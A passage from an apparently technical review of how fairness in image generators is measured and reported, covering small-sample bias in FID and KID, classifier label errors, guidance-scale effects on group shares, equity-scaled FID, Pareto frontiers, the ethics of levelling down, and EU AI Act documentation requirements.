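| With Fair-GRPO | 0.788 | 134.5 | 0.224 | 5.759 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.521 | 143.3 | 0.229 | 5.792 |
| With Fair-GRPO | 0.677 | 135.1 | 0.232 | 5.760 |

The fairness index measures how evenly the groups appear, for neutral prompts and for prompts such as "a professional person". FID improved in both models, the match with the prompt rose slightly, and the aesthetic score fell slightly. (The text of the paper puts the fall for Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 0.0019, but the scores in its table differ by 0.032.)

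These quality scores are averages over all groups. They support the claim that the images as a whole did not get much worse, but an overall average can stay the same while every group's images get worse. Suppose that before training, images of men have an average aesthetic score of 5.70, images of women have an average of 5.90, and 80% of the images are of men. The overall average is 5.74. If training makes the shares equal and lowers both groups' scores by 0.06, the overall average is still 5.74. If men had the higher score instead, equal shares would lower the overall average even if neither group's scores changed. Such a shift in shares could explain the small fall in Fair-GRPO's aesthetic scores.

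The FID results have a similar ambiguity. If groups are more equally represented in the reference set than in the original model's output, some of the improvement in FID comes from the change in group proportions rather than from better images.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, also report preserving image quality, with a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. They first locate the few layers of the network with the most influence on gender and race. For each attribute they learn a vector from pairs of prompts that name the same occupation but different groups, and they add it to the image features at those layers early in generation. Their fairness score is

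$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_i |p_i-1/k|}{2(1-1/k)},$$

where $k$ is the number of groups and $p_i$ is the share of group $i$. With two groups, shares of 50/50 give 1 and shares of 90/10 give 0.2. The formula contains nothing about quality. The researchers describe their separate fidelity metrics as measuring the alignment and visual quality of the generated images, without reference to groups. To support a claim about each group, they would need to split those metrics by group.

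This kind of steering may well reduce image quality more for one group than for another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that a vector fitted directly to the difference between two prompts also picks up changes in lighting and background, which can reduce quality, so they limit the vector's size. If the generator must turn many men into women but few women into men, any remaining loss of quality would mostly affect the images of women.

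The main test has six images for each of 100 occupations, or 600 images. A group with a 10% share would have only about 60, too few for a reliable FID. Another test uses one image for each of 200 unrelated prompts to check that the method does no harm elsewhere, but that test isn't designed to detect a loss of quality for one group.

### Why small groups can look worse

FID comes out too high when it is computed from few images. The reason is easiest to see in the first part of the formula, the squared distance between two means. With $m$ generated images and $n$ real ones, the expected value of the estimate is

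$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_g-\hat\mu_r\|^2 = \|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)}{m}+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)}{n}.$$

The last two terms are the random errors in the two sample means. Squaring makes these errors positive, so they do not cancel, and even a perfect generator scores above 0. If the total variance is 100 in both sets, the errors add 0.04 to FID with 5,000 images in each set but 4 with 50. The covariance part of FID is also unreliable with few images, because 50 images can differ from their mean in at most 49 directions, while Inception has 2,048 features.

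The two scores at the start of this section came from the eyeglasses experiment, at steering strength 200. Measuring FID on 2,000 images instead of 5,000 raised it by 7.6 points, while the best steering had improved it by only 4.6 points.

Fairness training can trigger this bias. Suppose an evaluator generates 10,000 images and then sorts them into groups. If training raises a group's share from 5% to 50%, the number of its generated images rises from 500 to 5,000. The group's FID would then fall even if its images were no better. Generating the same number of images for each group before and after training avoids this.

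Ibrahim and colleagues measured the bias from small samples on chest X-rays when they checked their CompDiff results. They recomputed radiology FID on random subsets of groups that had many images. FID was 12% higher with 150 images than with 600, and 25% higher with 60. With 50 images, it rose for all 32 combinations of generator and group they examined, by 15% to 49%.

They then repeated this with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). KID uses the same kind of features but compares images in pairs, with a similarity function $k$:

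$$\mathrm{KID} = \underbrace{\overline{k(x,x')}}_{\text{two real}} + \underbrace{\overline{k(y,y')}}_{\text{two generated}} - 2\,\underbrace{\overline{k(x,y)}}_{\text{one of each}}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs, leaving out each image's comparison with itself, which would raise the first two terms. If the two distributions are the same, a real and a generated image are on average as similar as two real ones, and the expected score is 0. On the same subsets of X-rays, KID changed by less than 1% on average. An unbiased score can still be noisy, and a single KID from 50 images may be far above or below the true value.

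It is also possible to correct FID. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, so one can compute FID at several sample sizes, fit the line

$$\mathrm{FID}_n \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{b}{n},$$

and use $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ as the estimate for unlimited data. This worked only partly on the X-rays. Across a wide range of sizes the slope $b$ was about 66, but near the sizes of the actual groups it was about 205. At 150 images, the fitted line therefore removes 0.44 points when the local slope implies a bias of about 1.4. In a test where the researchers knew the score from many more images, the correction closed only 36% of the difference.

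Comparing generators within one group does not require an exact correction, because most of the bias is the same for every generator if all are scored on the same number of images. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether other estimators would change the ranking of the generators within each of 42 groups.

| Estimator | Groups with the same winner | Groups with the same full ranking |
|---|---|---|
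| FID corrected for the number of generated images | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42 |
| FID corrected for generated and real images | 41 of 42 | 41 of 42 |
| KID | 38 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Small-sample bias is therefore unlikely to explain CompDiff's advantage over the other generators. But the check on unseen combinations left out the four smallest groups, which had fewer than 120 images, where the bias matters most. It also used only one trained model per method for each set of withheld groups, so it does not measure variation between training runs.

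The bias may not cancel completely either. By the formula above, the error from the generated images grows with their variance, so a generator that produces repetitive images gets a slightly smaller penalty than one whose images vary more.

### When one group is more varied than another

Removing the small-sample bias does not make scores comparable between groups. On chest X-rays, the combinations of age, sex and race that Ibrahim and colleagues withheld from training had a radiology FID about 13% lower than well-represented combinations. The difference was about 14% when they used the same number of images for every group and 16% with KID. Lower scores are supposed to mean better images, so these results would imply that the generators drew the withheld combinations better than the ones they had trained on.

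Ibrahim and colleagues do not believe that. They suggest that real X-rays from a rare combination may be more alike, which makes them easier to match. They compare generators only within a group and advise against treating differences in score between groups as differences in quality.

For example, if FID is computed on a single feature with the same mean in real and generated images, it equals $(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$ are the feature's standard deviations in the real and generated images. Suppose $\sigma_r$ is 1 in a uniform group and 2 in a varied group, and the generator produces half of the real spread in both. The FIDs are 0.25 and 1, although the generator has lost the same fraction of each group's variety.

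Now suppose better training raises the generated spread to three quarters of the real spread in both groups. The FIDs fall to 0.0625 and 0.25, and the gap between them falls from 0.75 to about 0.19. A general improvement to the generator has cut the gap by three quarters without targeting either group.

If FID used only one feature, dividing it by the group's variance would solve this. But it uses thousands, and there is no obvious divisor because one group may vary mainly in pose and another mainly in lighting. Relative perplexity addresses a similar problem for languages by using a separate baseline for each, but a poor baseline distorts that comparison too.

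### The network that supplies the features

Changing from Inception to RadImageNet, the medical network behind radiology FID, sometimes reverses a result.

| Comparison | Inception FID | Radiology FID |
|---|---|---|
| Eye scans, CompDiff | 60.1 | 5.76 |
| Eye scans, FairDiffusion | 64.2 | 5.51 |
| Chest X-rays, CompDiff with pairwise combination of attributes | 71.2 | 6.34 |
| Chest X-rays, CompDiff with an unstructured combination | 80.5 | 5.28 |

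On eye scans, CompDiff scores better than FairDiffusion with Inception features and worse with radiology features. The two versions of CompDiff in the lower half of the table also switch order. Ibrahim and colleagues rely mainly on Inception for eye scans, because RadImageNet, the radiology model, was not trained on that kind of image, and on radiology features to compare groups on chest X-rays. These choices are sensible, but either column alone would make the results look simpler than the evidence supports.

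The network also affects how certain a result looks. On patient combinations that the generators had not seen in training, CompDiff had the lowest average radiology FID in all 16 cases. Its average lead over the ordinary generator RoentGen-v2 was 2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 3.7. With Inception features, CompDiff led in 12 of the 16 cases, and the interval for its average lead ran from −3.5 to 24.7 points, which includes zero.

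A network may also be less sensitive to some groups than to others. If it was trained on few faces from one group, it might map different faces from that group to similar features. Real and generated images would then have similar features, and the group's FID would be good even if people could easily see flaws in the generated images. Human ratings for each group would help to detect this.

### Errors in the group labels

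The classifiers that sort generated images into groups make mistakes. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested several on 518 generated images. Their own classifier got gender, age and race all correct for 89.7% of the images, compared with 77.8% for FairFace, a widely used classifier.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can do badly on a small group. Suppose 5% of images show group B and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both groups. Out of 1,000 images, it correctly labels about 47.5 of the 50 images of group B, but it also mislabels about 47.5 of the 950 images of group A as group B. The measured share of group B is 9.5%, almost twice the true one, and half of the images that count toward group B's quality show group A.

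The share can be corrected if the error rates are known. If the classifier is right for a fraction $\alpha_B$ of group B and $\alpha_A$ of group A, then

$$\text{true share of B} = \frac{\text{measured share}-(1-\alpha_A)}{\alpha_A+\alpha_B-1}.$$

In the example, this gives $(0.095-0.05)/0.90=0.05$, the true value. *Debias Anything* uses a correction of this kind, called CLEAM, for gender and eyeglasses. The researchers could not apply it to race on one of their face collections because that collection has no race labels for measuring the classifier's error rates.

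This correction fixes a group's share but not its quality score, because it does not identify which images have the wrong label. Mislabeled images from a well-served group can make a badly served one look better. The error rates may also change after training, for instance if a fairness method makes more faces ambiguous.

Scores can also mislead when the same classifier is used for training and testing. Fair-GRPO's reward and Chen, Zhou and colleagues' fairness index both depend on labels from their classifier. If the model learned to add some detail that the classifier mistakes for a sign of age or race, both would rise. The index rose steadily on new test prompts, and they take this as evidence that the model did not exploit flaws in the reward, but such a detail could also produce that rise. A different classifier or human labels would give a more independent test.

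In medical images, it is often unclear what a label measures. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a classifier may predict race from an X-ray by picking up on the hospital, the scanning procedure or how common a disease is among certain patients. A generator could therefore be scored as matching the requested race by imitating one hospital's scans. The researchers treat agreement with the race label as agreement with the dataset's categories, not as evidence of biological accuracy or fairness.

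### How strongly the prompt steers the image

Most text-to-image models have a setting called the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. A higher scale makes images match the prompt better but reduces their variety, and it can also change the group shares. In theory, guidance with scale $w$ aims for the distribution

$$p^w(x\mid y)\ \propto\ p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^w,$$

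where $x$ is an image and $y$ is the prompt. Suppose the model draws men and women equally often without a prompt, and an image of a man fits the prompt "doctor" 1.5 times as well as an image of a woman. The ratio of men to women is then $1.5^w$. Men make up 60% of the doctors at a scale of 1, 77% at 3 and 95% at 7.5. Real sampling only approximates this distribution.

Debiasing a model at one scale does not necessarily fix its shares at another. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, divide the error in a group's share into two parts:

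$$\underbrace{Q^w-T}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{Q^w-Q^{w_{\text{ref}}}}_{\text{from guidance}} + \underbrace{Q^{w_{\text{ref}}}-T}_{\text{from the model}}$$

Here $T$ is the target share, $Q^w$ is the share at scale $w$, and $w_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference scale. For a debiased model, $w_{\text{ref}}$ is the scale at which developers debiased it. If the target is 50% women, and the model draws 48% at its reference scale but 40% at a higher one, the total error is −10 points, of which −2 come from the model and −8 from the change of scale.

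Kim and colleagues tested two debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 33 occupations. Developers had debiased both at a guidance scale of 7.5, and the researchers sampled from them at five scales from 2.5 to 12.5. For each occupation, they took the difference between the highest and lowest share of women across the five scales. This difference averaged 19.3 percentage points for the fine-tuned version and 13.2 points for the version with edits to the layers that connect the text to the image.

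The researchers' method, StayFair, reduces these differences to 9.4 and 7.6 points. Standard guidance compares the model's prediction for the prompt with its prediction for an empty prompt. If the prediction for the empty prompt leans toward women, subtracting it pushes the result toward men. StayFair shifts the empty prompt along a direction between "male" and "female" until the gender shares are about the same at the lowest and highest guidance scales. The match with the prompt and two scores for image quality hardly changed, but these scores again pool men and women.

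Some of the remaining 7.6 and 9.4 points is probably random error. The gap between the highest and lowest of several estimates can't be negative, so random errors tend to widen it, much as they increase FID. With 100 images, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the gap across five independent estimates would average almost 12 points even if the scale had no effect. The gap would be smaller if the images at different scales started from the same noise.

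The researchers also trained the debiased models for several scales, either by varying the scale during training or by training a separate model for each one. Both approaches left the shares less stable than StayFair did. Their results suggest that a fairness score measured only at the default scale may not hold for users who change the scale.

Guidance can also distort quality comparisons. If a developer samples the original model at one guidance scale and the fairness-trained model at another, the difference in FID reflects both the training and the change in guidance. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this by using a scale of 7.5 for all three of their generators.

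In Kim and colleagues' tests on a smaller face generator, StayFair reduced the variation in the share of women among images of people with blond hair from 39 to 12 points and improved FID from 22.7 to 19.7. The reference set had the target shares, so a method that keeps the shares near the target would get a better FID even if its images of men and women did not improve.

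## How should the trade-off be reported and judged?

Even with a sound score for every group, a developer has to decide whether the fairness-trained model is better than the original. Most papers reduce the group scores to one number, and the choice of number can change which model looks best. A fuller report shows which groups gained or lost quality, but whether the losses are acceptable is a moral question.

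### How the summary number changes the ranking

In this invented example, a generator has an FID of 3.0 for group A and 5.0 for group B, and three kinds of fairness training turn it into models X, Y and Z.

| Model | A | B | Gap | Variance | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.0 |
| X | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 4.10 | 4.2 |
| Y | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 5.25 | 5.3 |
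| Z | 2.9 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.72 | 3.75 | 4.6 |

Y is the best model by the gap, although it is worse than the original for both groups. The variance gives the same ranking, because with two groups it is the square of half the gap. X has the best worst-group score, improving B by 0.8 but worsening A by 1.0. Z has the best average and is the only model that harms neither group. A good average doesn't guarantee that both groups are unharmed, since a model with FIDs of 1.0 for A and 5.5 for B would average 3.25 and still be worse for B than the original.

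*The Benefits and Risks of Transductive Approaches for AI Fairness* (2024) measures fairness in generators by the gap in FID between the worst class and the best. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, who worked on medical images, use the variance. The variances Zhang and colleagues report, 604 for ordinary training and 327 for their method, match those of the three group FIDs when the sum of squared deviations is divided by two. Dividing by three, which is also common, would give 403 and 218. Zhang and colleagues instead describe their measure as the variance across 15 subcategories (three groups by five diseases), which would mix differences between diseases with differences between groups. Readers can't compare variances from two papers without knowing the groups and the divisor.

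Li and colleagues also support their claim of fairness with a plot in which the groups' images overlap, and they interpret the older models' separate clusters as a sign of learned bias. But real photographs of light and dark skin differ, so some separation is correct, and a generator that gave every patient similar skin would produce more overlap. Such a plot needs to be shown with one of real images so that readers can see how much separation to expect.

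The worst-group score avoids the problem with Y, but it ignores every other group, so a model with 4.6 for both groups would tie with Z. It is also noisy when there are many groups, because the worst score is often partly due to chance. The group with that score tends to do better when measured again, even if the model hasn't changed.

This may have affected one result from Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained disease classifiers on images from CompDiff and from RoentGen-v2. In each of 48 training set-ups, they picked the group that scored lowest with RoentGen-v2 and checked whether it did better with CompDiff. It did in 84% of comparisons by sex, 88% by race and 72% by age. Some of these gains are probably regression to the mean, but others may be real, since the median gain was positive for all ten groups. Picking the worst group on one set of test images and scoring it on another would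 remove the bias from luck in the choice of test images.

### Equity-scaled FID

Some papers on medical images combine overall quality and equality in one score. Ibrahim and colleagues, who credit the score partly to Luo and colleagues, define equity-scaled FID for $n$ groups as

$$\text{ES-FID}=\mathrm{FID}\cdot\left(1+\frac{1}{n\,\mathrm{FID}}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\mathrm{FID}-\mathrm{FID}_j\right|\right)=\mathrm{FID}+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\mathrm{FID}-\mathrm{FID}_j\right|,$$

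where FID without a subscript is the overall score. The overall FID cancels in the second term, so despite its name the score doesn't scale anything.

What it measures depends on where the overall FID lies:

- If the overall FID is below every group's FID, the absolute values drop out and ES-FID is simply the average of the group FIDs. It then contains no information about equality.
- If there are two groups and the overall FID lies between theirs, ES-FID is the overall FID plus half the gap.
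- If the overall FID is above every group's FID, ES-FID is twice the overall FID minus the group average. Improving a group while the overall FID stays the same then makes the score worse.

The overall FID is often lower than every group's FID, because errors can cancel when the groups are pooled and because the pooled set is larger. This was true for all eight versions of the face generators that Vérine and colleagues tested and for all five methods in Zhang and colleagues' skin results. In the invented example, if the overall FID is below both groups' FIDs for every model, ES-FID equals the average and Z ranks first. If the overall FID is exactly halfway between the two groups' FIDs, ES-FID equals the worst-group score and X ranks first.

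Conversely, ES-FID can add a penalty for unequal quality when both groups are drawn equally well but in the wrong shares. In the earlier one-feature example, the generator that draws both groups perfectly, but equally often instead of 80/20, has group FIDs of 0 and an overall FID of 0.38. Its ES-FID is 0.76.

Small groups can also distort the score. On eye scans, the FIDs for small groups were several times the overall FID, and Ibrahim and colleagues consider the scores for single attributes more reliable than the score for combinations of attributes.

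### A smaller gap with no winners

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into the problem with gap measures before it became an issue for generators. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested a range of fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The existing methods narrowed the gap between men and women on standard measures, but all of them lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, and usually for both groups.

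Their explanation is that large networks fit the training photographs almost perfectly for every group, so a rule that demands equal error on those photographs is already satisfied. The gap on new photographs comes from how well the network generalizes, which the rule doesn't address. A method can still narrow that gap by making the classifier worse overall, since a classifier that guesses at random treats every group alike.

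Zietlow and colleagues created extra training images for a classifier by blending similar faces inside an image generator, concentrating on whichever group was doing worst. With 10,000 training photographs, accuracy rose from 85.68% to 85.93% for the worst group and from 89.41% to 89.57% overall. But the gap in true positive rates (the share of actual positives that the classifier finds) widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. Someone judging only by that gap would have rejected the new model, even though it was more accurate both overall and for the worst group.

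A real trade-off appeared when the photographs were divided into four groups, by gender and by whether the person had the trait the classifier was meant to detect. With 160,000 photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. The paper recommends judging a model by its error on the worst group and collecting more data for that group.

### What to report

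Mittelstadt and colleagues object that fairness papers collapse two or more group measurements into one difference, so readers can't see who is harmed. They accept the gap as a warning sign but would not use it to choose models. The main tables in Vérine and colleagues have this flaw, since they show only gaps and the group scores are in an appendix. In their discussion, they also name conditional training as a method that raised the overall FID of the VP face model, but min-max training, the method they favor, raised it just as much.

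A report should give each group's scores before and after training, with the numbers of real and generated images. Researchers should choose the groups before they see the results. With 32 groups and 95% intervals, an average of one or two groups will show a "significant" change even if training changed nothing.

Papers should report realism and variety scores in separate columns, because a loss of variety is easy to miss in a combined score. They should also compute overall FID against two reference sets, one with the original group shares and one with balanced shares, so that readers can tell whether a change in FID comes from the group shares or from the images themselves.

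Several training runs are necessary to separate the effect of a method from luck. What matters most is an interval for the difference between two methods. For methods with average scores $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs, the usual interval is

$$(\bar y_1-\bar y_2)\pm t\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}},$$

where $t$ grows when there are few runs. Ibrahim and colleagues use this approach for patient groups that they left out of training. Applied to their overall FIDs on chest X-rays, with three runs per method, it gives these results:

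| Comparison with RoentGen-v2 | Change in FID | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FairDiffusion (reweighting) | −2.8 | −13.1 to +7.5 |
| CompDiff (redesign) | −13.7 | −25.7 to −1.7 |

Three runs were enough to detect the gain from the redesign, but not to tell whether reweighting helped or harmed. Calculating the intervals also required assuming that scores are roughly normally distributed, which Ibrahim and colleagues note three runs can't confirm.

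The comparison model should be the original with the same amount of further ordinary training, which the face experiment lacked.

The rule for choosing which version to release also matters, because training produces many versions with different balances between groups. Ibrahim and colleagues report that they kept the version with the lowest FID on validation images, provided that classifiers recognised the requested sex in at least 98% of images and the requested race in at least 92%, and that the error in apparent age was below ten years. These thresholds exclude versions that have a good FID but follow requests poorly. They don't set a minimum quality for any group, so a version that produced better images of a rare group could be rejected in favour of one with a slightly lower overall FID.

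### An example of a filled-in report

Suppose that group A supplies 80% of the training images and group B 20%, and that fairness training also makes the two groups appear equally often. All the numbers below are invented. The middle two columns show scores averaged over five training runs, and each group score uses 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images. The last column compares the two kinds of further training.

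| Score | Original | More ordinary training | Fairness training | Effect of fairness training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: FID | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | +0.2 (+0.1 to +0.3) |
| A: precision (%) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 (−1 to +1) |
| A: coverage (%) | 85 | 84 | 82 | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| B: FID | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 | −0.6 (−0.9 to −0.3) |
| B: precision (%) | 88 | 88 | 88 | 0 (−2 to +2) |
| B: coverage (%) | 70 | 70 | 77 | +7 (+4 to +10) |
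| Overall FID, 80/20 reference | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 | +0.4 (+0.3 to +0.5) |
| Overall FID, balanced reference | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | −0.5 (−0.6 to −0.4) |

*Released version: the one with the lowest worst-group FID on validation images, out of 20 saved per run.*

The trade-off here is between groups. B's images became more varied and A's slightly less so, while realism stayed about the same for both. A's FID is 0.4 worse than with the original model, but any further training would have caused half of that. The overall FID got worse against one reference and better against the other, mostly because the group shares changed. If a paper reported only that the gap fell from 2.0 to 1.1, readers could not work out any of this.

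### Reporting a curve instead of one setting

Most fairness methods have a strength setting, and a table like the one above shows results for only one value. A developer who tries ten values and publishes the best-looking one can make almost any method look good. Plotting the results for every value shows how much overall quality drops with each further gain in fairness.

In *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025) plot each setting of a model by two scores. They keep the Pareto frontier, which is the set of settings that no other setting beats on one score without doing worse on the other.

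Their measure of usefulness is CLIPScore, the similarity between an image and its prompt according to the network CLIP. For fairness they use normalized entropy,

$$\frac{-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)}{\log_2 n},$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of group $x$ and $n$ is the number of groups. It is 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one appears. This measures proportion fairness, not equal quality.

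They used a single prompt, "The face of a nurse", and had a vision-language model label the gender, ethnicity and age of each face. They tried 50 settings each for the debiasing methods Fair Diffusion and DeCoDi and the newer generator FLUX, with 100 images per setting. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the older generators that the two debiasing methods build on, appear only with their default settings. The table shows the defaults and some of the frontier settings. The last column is calculated from the entropy.

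| Model | CLIPScore | Gender entropy | Share of the rarer gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, default | 0.230 | 0.090 | 1% |
| Fair Diffusion, milder setting | 0.235 | 0.701 | 19% |
| Fair Diffusion, stronger setting | 0.234 | 0.946 | 36% |
| SDXL, default | 0.236 | 0.060 | 1% |
| DeCoDi, best match with prompt | 0.240 | 0.366 | 7% |
| DeCoDi, intermediate setting | 0.236 | 0.760 | 22% |
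| DeCoDi, most even | 0.225 | 0.999 | 48% |
| FLUX, default | 0.225 | 0 | 0% |
| FLUX, most even | 0.229 | 0.242 | 4% |

Both frontier settings of Fair Diffusion beat the default Stable Diffusion 1.5 on both scores. Both use a guidance scale of 12, which is higher than the default and could explain part of their higher CLIPScore. But the 50 settings also included a debiasing strength of 0 at each guidance scale, and none of those reached the frontier. Debiasing therefore showed no visible trade-off on these two measures.

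By Bochernitsan and colleagues' own scores, only three of DeCoDi's six frontier settings dominate the default SDXL, although they write that the entire frontier does. The other three match the prompt slightly less well than SDXL does.

The bigger problem they found was that DeCoDi, which had the best frontier, often produced distorted or cartoonish images, while FLUX, which did poorly on the plot, produced much more convincing faces. They warn that relying on the plot alone can select models that are "metrically optimal but practically unusable". CLIPScore measures whether an image shows a nurse's face, so a distorted one can still score well.

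They suggest adding a third axis for image quality, such as FID. An overall FID would show that the images had become distorted but not whether the distortion affected men and women equally. Scores based on 100 images are also noisy, so picking the best of 50 settings favors those that scored well by chance. Generating fresh images for the frontier settings and scoring them again would reduce this bias.

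How useful a frontier is depends on its axes. In the invented example at the start of the section, Y is on the frontier if the axes are average FID and the gap, because no other model has a smaller gap. If the axes are A's FID and B's FID, Y is excluded, because every other model is better for both groups. The original is also excluded, because Z dominates it, which leaves a choice between X and Z. With a separate axis for each of 32 groups, though, few models would dominate any other, so the frontier would exclude very few.

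### Is it acceptable to make the best-served group worse off?

Z is better for A by 1.1 points and X is better for B by 0.4 points, so choosing between them requires a view about what fairness should achieve.

On a strict egalitarian view, equality is good in itself and nothing else counts, so the best model is Y. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that few philosophers hold this view, but researchers adopt it by default when they measure fairness only by the gap between groups. The standard objection is that levelling down benefits no one. They give the example of Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public pools after a desegregation order instead of integrating them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access to public pools, but no one could swim in them, and the closure expressed contempt for the Black residents who had sought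 access.

Many egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several, so they can say that Y is better than the original in one respect but worse overall. This answers the objection to equality as a value but gives no reason to release Y.

Prioritarians care about how well off each group is, and give more weight to gains for those who are worse off. If a point of FID for B counts $w$ times as much as a point for A, X is better than the original when $w$ is above 1.25, but better than Z only when $w$ is above 2.75. In the most extreme version, only the worst-off group counts, so X is always the best choice. A developer who publishes the weight lets others see the value judgment and disagree with it.

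On a third view, every group should reach a minimum standard, and inequality above it doesn't matter. If the standard is an FID of 4.5, only X passes. If it is 4.8, X and Z both pass, and the developer can choose Z for its better average. Mittelstadt and colleagues favor this approach, which they call minimum rate constraints. They tested it on census data, with a classifier that gave women positive decisions less often than men. Requiring equal rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men, while requiring a minimum rate raised the rate for women to match the rate for men but lowered overall accuracy more.

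That method doesn't carry over directly to generators. A classifier can always give a group more positive decisions by lowering a threshold, but no such control raises image quality. If the best available model has an FID of 5 for a group, requiring 4.5 or lower means not releasing the model, or not offering it for that group. A single FID threshold would also set a different standard for different groups, because their real images differ in variety. A standard based on human ratings, such as the share of images that experts accept as realistic, would be easier to defend.

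Much of the apparent disagreement about losses for the best-served group disappears once their cause is clear. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that help no one, so they would accept X if B could not have reached 4.2 with a smaller loss for A.

Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss two arguments for accepting a loss that brings the worse-served group no direct gain, although they doubt that either often applies to machine learning.

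Fairness may require making one group worse off when groups compete. If a college spends so much on men's sport that it can't afford to spend as much on women's, for example, it may have to cut the men's budget. Cancer screening is different, because detecting fewer cancers in men doesn't help women. Lowering image quality for one group usually doesn't help another either, but some uses of generators are competitive. If a language model writes excellent job applications in one dialect and mediocre ones in another, speakers of the second dialect lose jobs because of the gap itself. Making the better applications worse would help those speakers, although it would still waste quality that employers and applicants value. A shared model's capacity is also limited, but using it to improve results for another group is an ordinary trade-off and needs no special defence.

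The other argument is that levelling down can create pressure for change. In 2004, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support, because it was temporary and aimed at extending the right to everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly lower a model's performance for the best-served group, so that a company could not profit from a model that fails everyone else. But they add that levelling down doesn't cause change by itself. For a medical image generator, delaying the release would apply the same pressure without giving anyone worse images.

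### What official documentation rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to include in their technical documentation (Annex IV) the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend it to be used. The wording suits a system that makes decisions about people better than a generator, whose images and texts usually have no single correct answer to compare with.

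Many large image and text generators fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. The documentation required for these models, listed in Annex XI, includes methods for detecting biases in the data but doesn't explicitly include quality scores by group.

Medical researchers ask for more in their own guidance, which has no legal force. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review of the field, recommends reporting performance, with a measure of uncertainty, for subgroups defined in advance, and testing on outside data. A developer could follow both the review and Annex IV and still publish only the final model's scores, which would not show whether fairness training had made the model perform worse for any group.
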